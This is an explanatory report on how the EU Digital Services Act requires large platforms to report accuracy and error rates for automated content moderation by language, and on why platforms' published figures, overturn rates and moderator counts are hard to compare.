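The Digital Services Act, the European Union's (EU) main law on online platforms, requires Meta to publish some error rates for Maltese, Irish and the other official EU languages. Meta publishes none for Arabic. Article 15 of the act requires most online services that use automated moderation to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must publish these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States".

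A platform falls under Article 42 if at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population, use it each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the list of these platforms grew in August 2026 to include Reddit, whose content is mostly posts and comments. A news site with a comment section is usually far too small to qualify.

The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, object that it doesn't specify which data to test on or how to decide which answers are correct. They add that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is unsuitable when abuse is rare. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99% accurate.

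*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates. The first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Platforms must report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that are correct) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches). The false-positive rate (FPR) appears only among the examples of what platforms may discuss in an accompanying text.

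The instructions call for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall. A set of removed posts contains none of the abuse the system missed, so recall within it is always 100%. To calculate a meaningful recall or FPR, a platform also has to examine posts it left up, and the instructions include no method for choosing them.

### The first reports in the common format

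Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. The paper describes LinkedIn inconsistently, in one passage as reporting figures for 22 languages and in another as reporting by country.

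None of the three required measures is an FPR. But if a platform calculated all three from the same set of posts, they are enough to work one out. With p for the share of those posts that break the rules:

p = (1 − accuracy) / [recall × (1 − precision) / precision + 1 − recall]

FPR = p / (1 − p) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table applies this to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

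| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied p | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | under 1% | under 0.03% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 0.6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | about 60% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

Facebook and YouTube seem to have counted all the harmless posts that they left alone. X and TikTok seem to have used collections in which most posts broke the rules, perhaps because their systems had already flagged those posts. TikTok's implied FPR therefore doesn't measure errors on ordinary videos, and because of rounding it could be anything above about 40%. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy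 of at least 89%. The figures may be averages over several systems.

YouTube's false positive rate is very low because the system caught almost none of the content it should have caught. Its accuracy is still close to 99%, as we would expect from Wei and colleagues' objection.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. TikTok reported 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation of videos and ads in 2024, according to Euronews (2024). The drop to 91.8% could reflect the new format rather than worse moderation. Meta's figures also differ between reports. Its EU reports give a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram in the second half of 2025, but for the third quarter Meta put global precision at "more than 90%" and "more than 87%". The EU figures cover only automated decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

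### Facebook's figures for each language

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the last Facebook report before the common templates, covers the first half of 2025. It uses an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically removed content that Meta later restored.

| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
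| English | 10.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with a language's number of speakers. Maltese and Irish both have few speakers, yet Maltese has the highest rate of the 24 languages and Irish one of the lowest. The table doesn't include the number of removals in each language, so readers can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

Meta calls the measure a "directionally approximate indicator" because some restored posts had not been removed in error, and some posts removed in error are never restored. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. Subtracting that from 100% gives about 96%, the precision that Facebook reported for the following six months, so the later figure may also be based on restored content.

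### Why successful appeals don't give a false-positive rate

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that a platform wrongly removes, whereas the overturn rate is the share of removed posts that it restores. If a platform removes 1,000 harmless posts, users appeal 10% of the removals, and half of those appeals succeed, only 50 of the 1,000 errors appear in the statistics.

In the invented example below, only authors of harmless posts appeal, and half of them succeed.

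| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts written | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Abusive posts removed | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of wrongly affected authors who appeal | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Posts restored | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| FPR | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Speakers of B seem five times better served than speakers of A, although the classifier treats them identically. Speakers of C have twice the FPR of A and still appear to be better off. The overturn rate is a product of three things:

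overturn rate = share of removals that are wrong × appeal rate × success rate

People may appeal less if they find the form confusing or expect a reviewer not to understand their language. The success rate also depends on the reviewers. If they make the same mistake as the classifier, they reject the appeal and the error isn't counted.

Appeal rates differ a lot in practice. These percentages come from Facebook's figures for complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025, which Meta gives by type of violation but not by language:

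| Reason for removal | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |

The percentages include removals by human reviewers and are approximate, because some complaints concern earlier removals. Still, a language in which Facebook removes mostly nudity could have a much higher overturn rate than one in which it removes mostly spam, even if the classifiers handle both languages equally well. Abusive comments are also a small part of the total, since hateful conduct and bullying together made up fewer than a tenth of the 23.8 million removals.

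Appeals are more useful for following one platform over time. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number and success of appeals to check whether a surge in Meta's removals came from over-blocking. This works as long as people stay equally likely to appeal, which may soon change at Meta. The company promises more accessible complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. If twice as many people then appeal with the same success, the overturn rate will double even if the classifiers don't change.

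Figures from outside arbitration have a similar limit. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Users chose to bring these cases, which include complaints that a platform removed too little.

In Article 15 of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, point (d) requires reporting the number of decisions reversed after complaints, and point (e) separately requires the accuracy and error indicators. This suggests that reversals alone are not an adequate measure of error, since point (e) would add little if they were.

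A platform could estimate the FPR without relying on appeals. Speakers of each language would recheck a random sample of removals, and the platform would then calculate:

FPR = removals × share found wrong / harmless posts

Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts in a language that has 10 million harmless ones. If speakers of the language recheck 1,000 removals and find 80 wrong, the platform has removed about 8,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.08%. At 100 posts an hour, rechecking 1,000 removals in each of 24 languages would take 240 hours per report. That seems manageable for companies of this size, although the result would depend on whether the reviewers understand the dialect.

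### Dialects, length and unofficial languages

A single figure for a language can hide a much higher FPR for a dialect that a small share of its speakers use. In the templates, platforms are invited to describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, but only "where possible".

Platforms may report text separately from images, audio and video, but the templates have no breakdown by text length. The reported overall accuracy could therefore be similar for a system that misses abuse in long posts and one that wrongly flags harmless long posts.

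When a post mixes languages, the platform normally counts it under the main language of the offending part. It counts the post under two languages only if the violation concerns both equally. Errors caused by the mixing are therefore spread across the figures for single languages.

The templates cover the EU's 24 official languages. These include Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Catalan, which has around ten million. Arabic is also missing, though many people in the EU speak it. Article 42 might allow a broader list, since it refers to the official languages of the member states. Turkish, for example, is an official language of Cyprus but not of the EU. Platforms already moderate some of the missing languages. Euronews reports that TikTok told regulators in 2024 that it covered Arabic and Turkish in the EU.

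Figures by country include posts in Arabic or Catalan but combine them with the country's other posts, so a figure for Spain can't show whether Catalan speakers get more false positives than Spanish speakers.

Researchers can't easily fill these gaps from the EU's Transparency Database, where platforms submit a record of each moderation decision. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com were the only large platforms that filled in the language of the content, and none of them is a social network.

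### Moderators for each language

Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official language. Moderators count toward a language if they have at least level B2 (upper intermediate), which may not be enough to recognise a friendly insult or a regional expression. A moderator who qualifies in three languages counts three times, so the figures for individual languages can add up to far more than the total number of moderators.

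In the first reports to use the common format, Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handled content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. These figures don't show how many people are available to check a flagged comment in a given language.

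TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). In those six months, automated systems made 94.1% of its removals without human review. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok says that 97.6% of automated decisions in the previous period were "confirmed as correct", but doesn't say who confirmed them or how it chose the cases.

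*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares moderator staffing with the amount of hate speech in eight languages. It uses Twitter's staffing figures from August to October 2023 and assumes that three people review each tweet. On that basis, moderators could have reviewed about 25% of the hateful tweets in German and 1% of those in Spanish. The study does not measure false positives, but a site with so few reviewers also has little capacity to check its classifier's mistakes.

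### Reasons for the format and proposed changes

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules*, the Commission introduced the templates because platforms' reports had differed too much to compare. Under the regulation, reporting duties should be proportionate to a service's impact on society, so smaller services don't have to report by language.

Some platforms say they can't provide what the templates ask for. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content, so it used countries instead. Meta says some of its automation works independently of language. That is reasonable for a program that detects nudity or limits how fast an account can post, but a toxic-comment classifier depends on the language of the comment.

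Trujillo and colleagues propose clearer definitions, limited exceptions for platforms that can't follow the templates, and automatic checks before publication. These checks would detect a missing language or a wrong code, but not a precision figure based only on appeals.

On 2 December 2026, the European Commission discussed the format and quality of the data with the largest platforms and national regulators. Its account of the meeting, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation*, reports a commitment to cooperate but announces no amendment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the EU's rules on artificial intelligence in July, amends three other laws but not the Digital Services Act.
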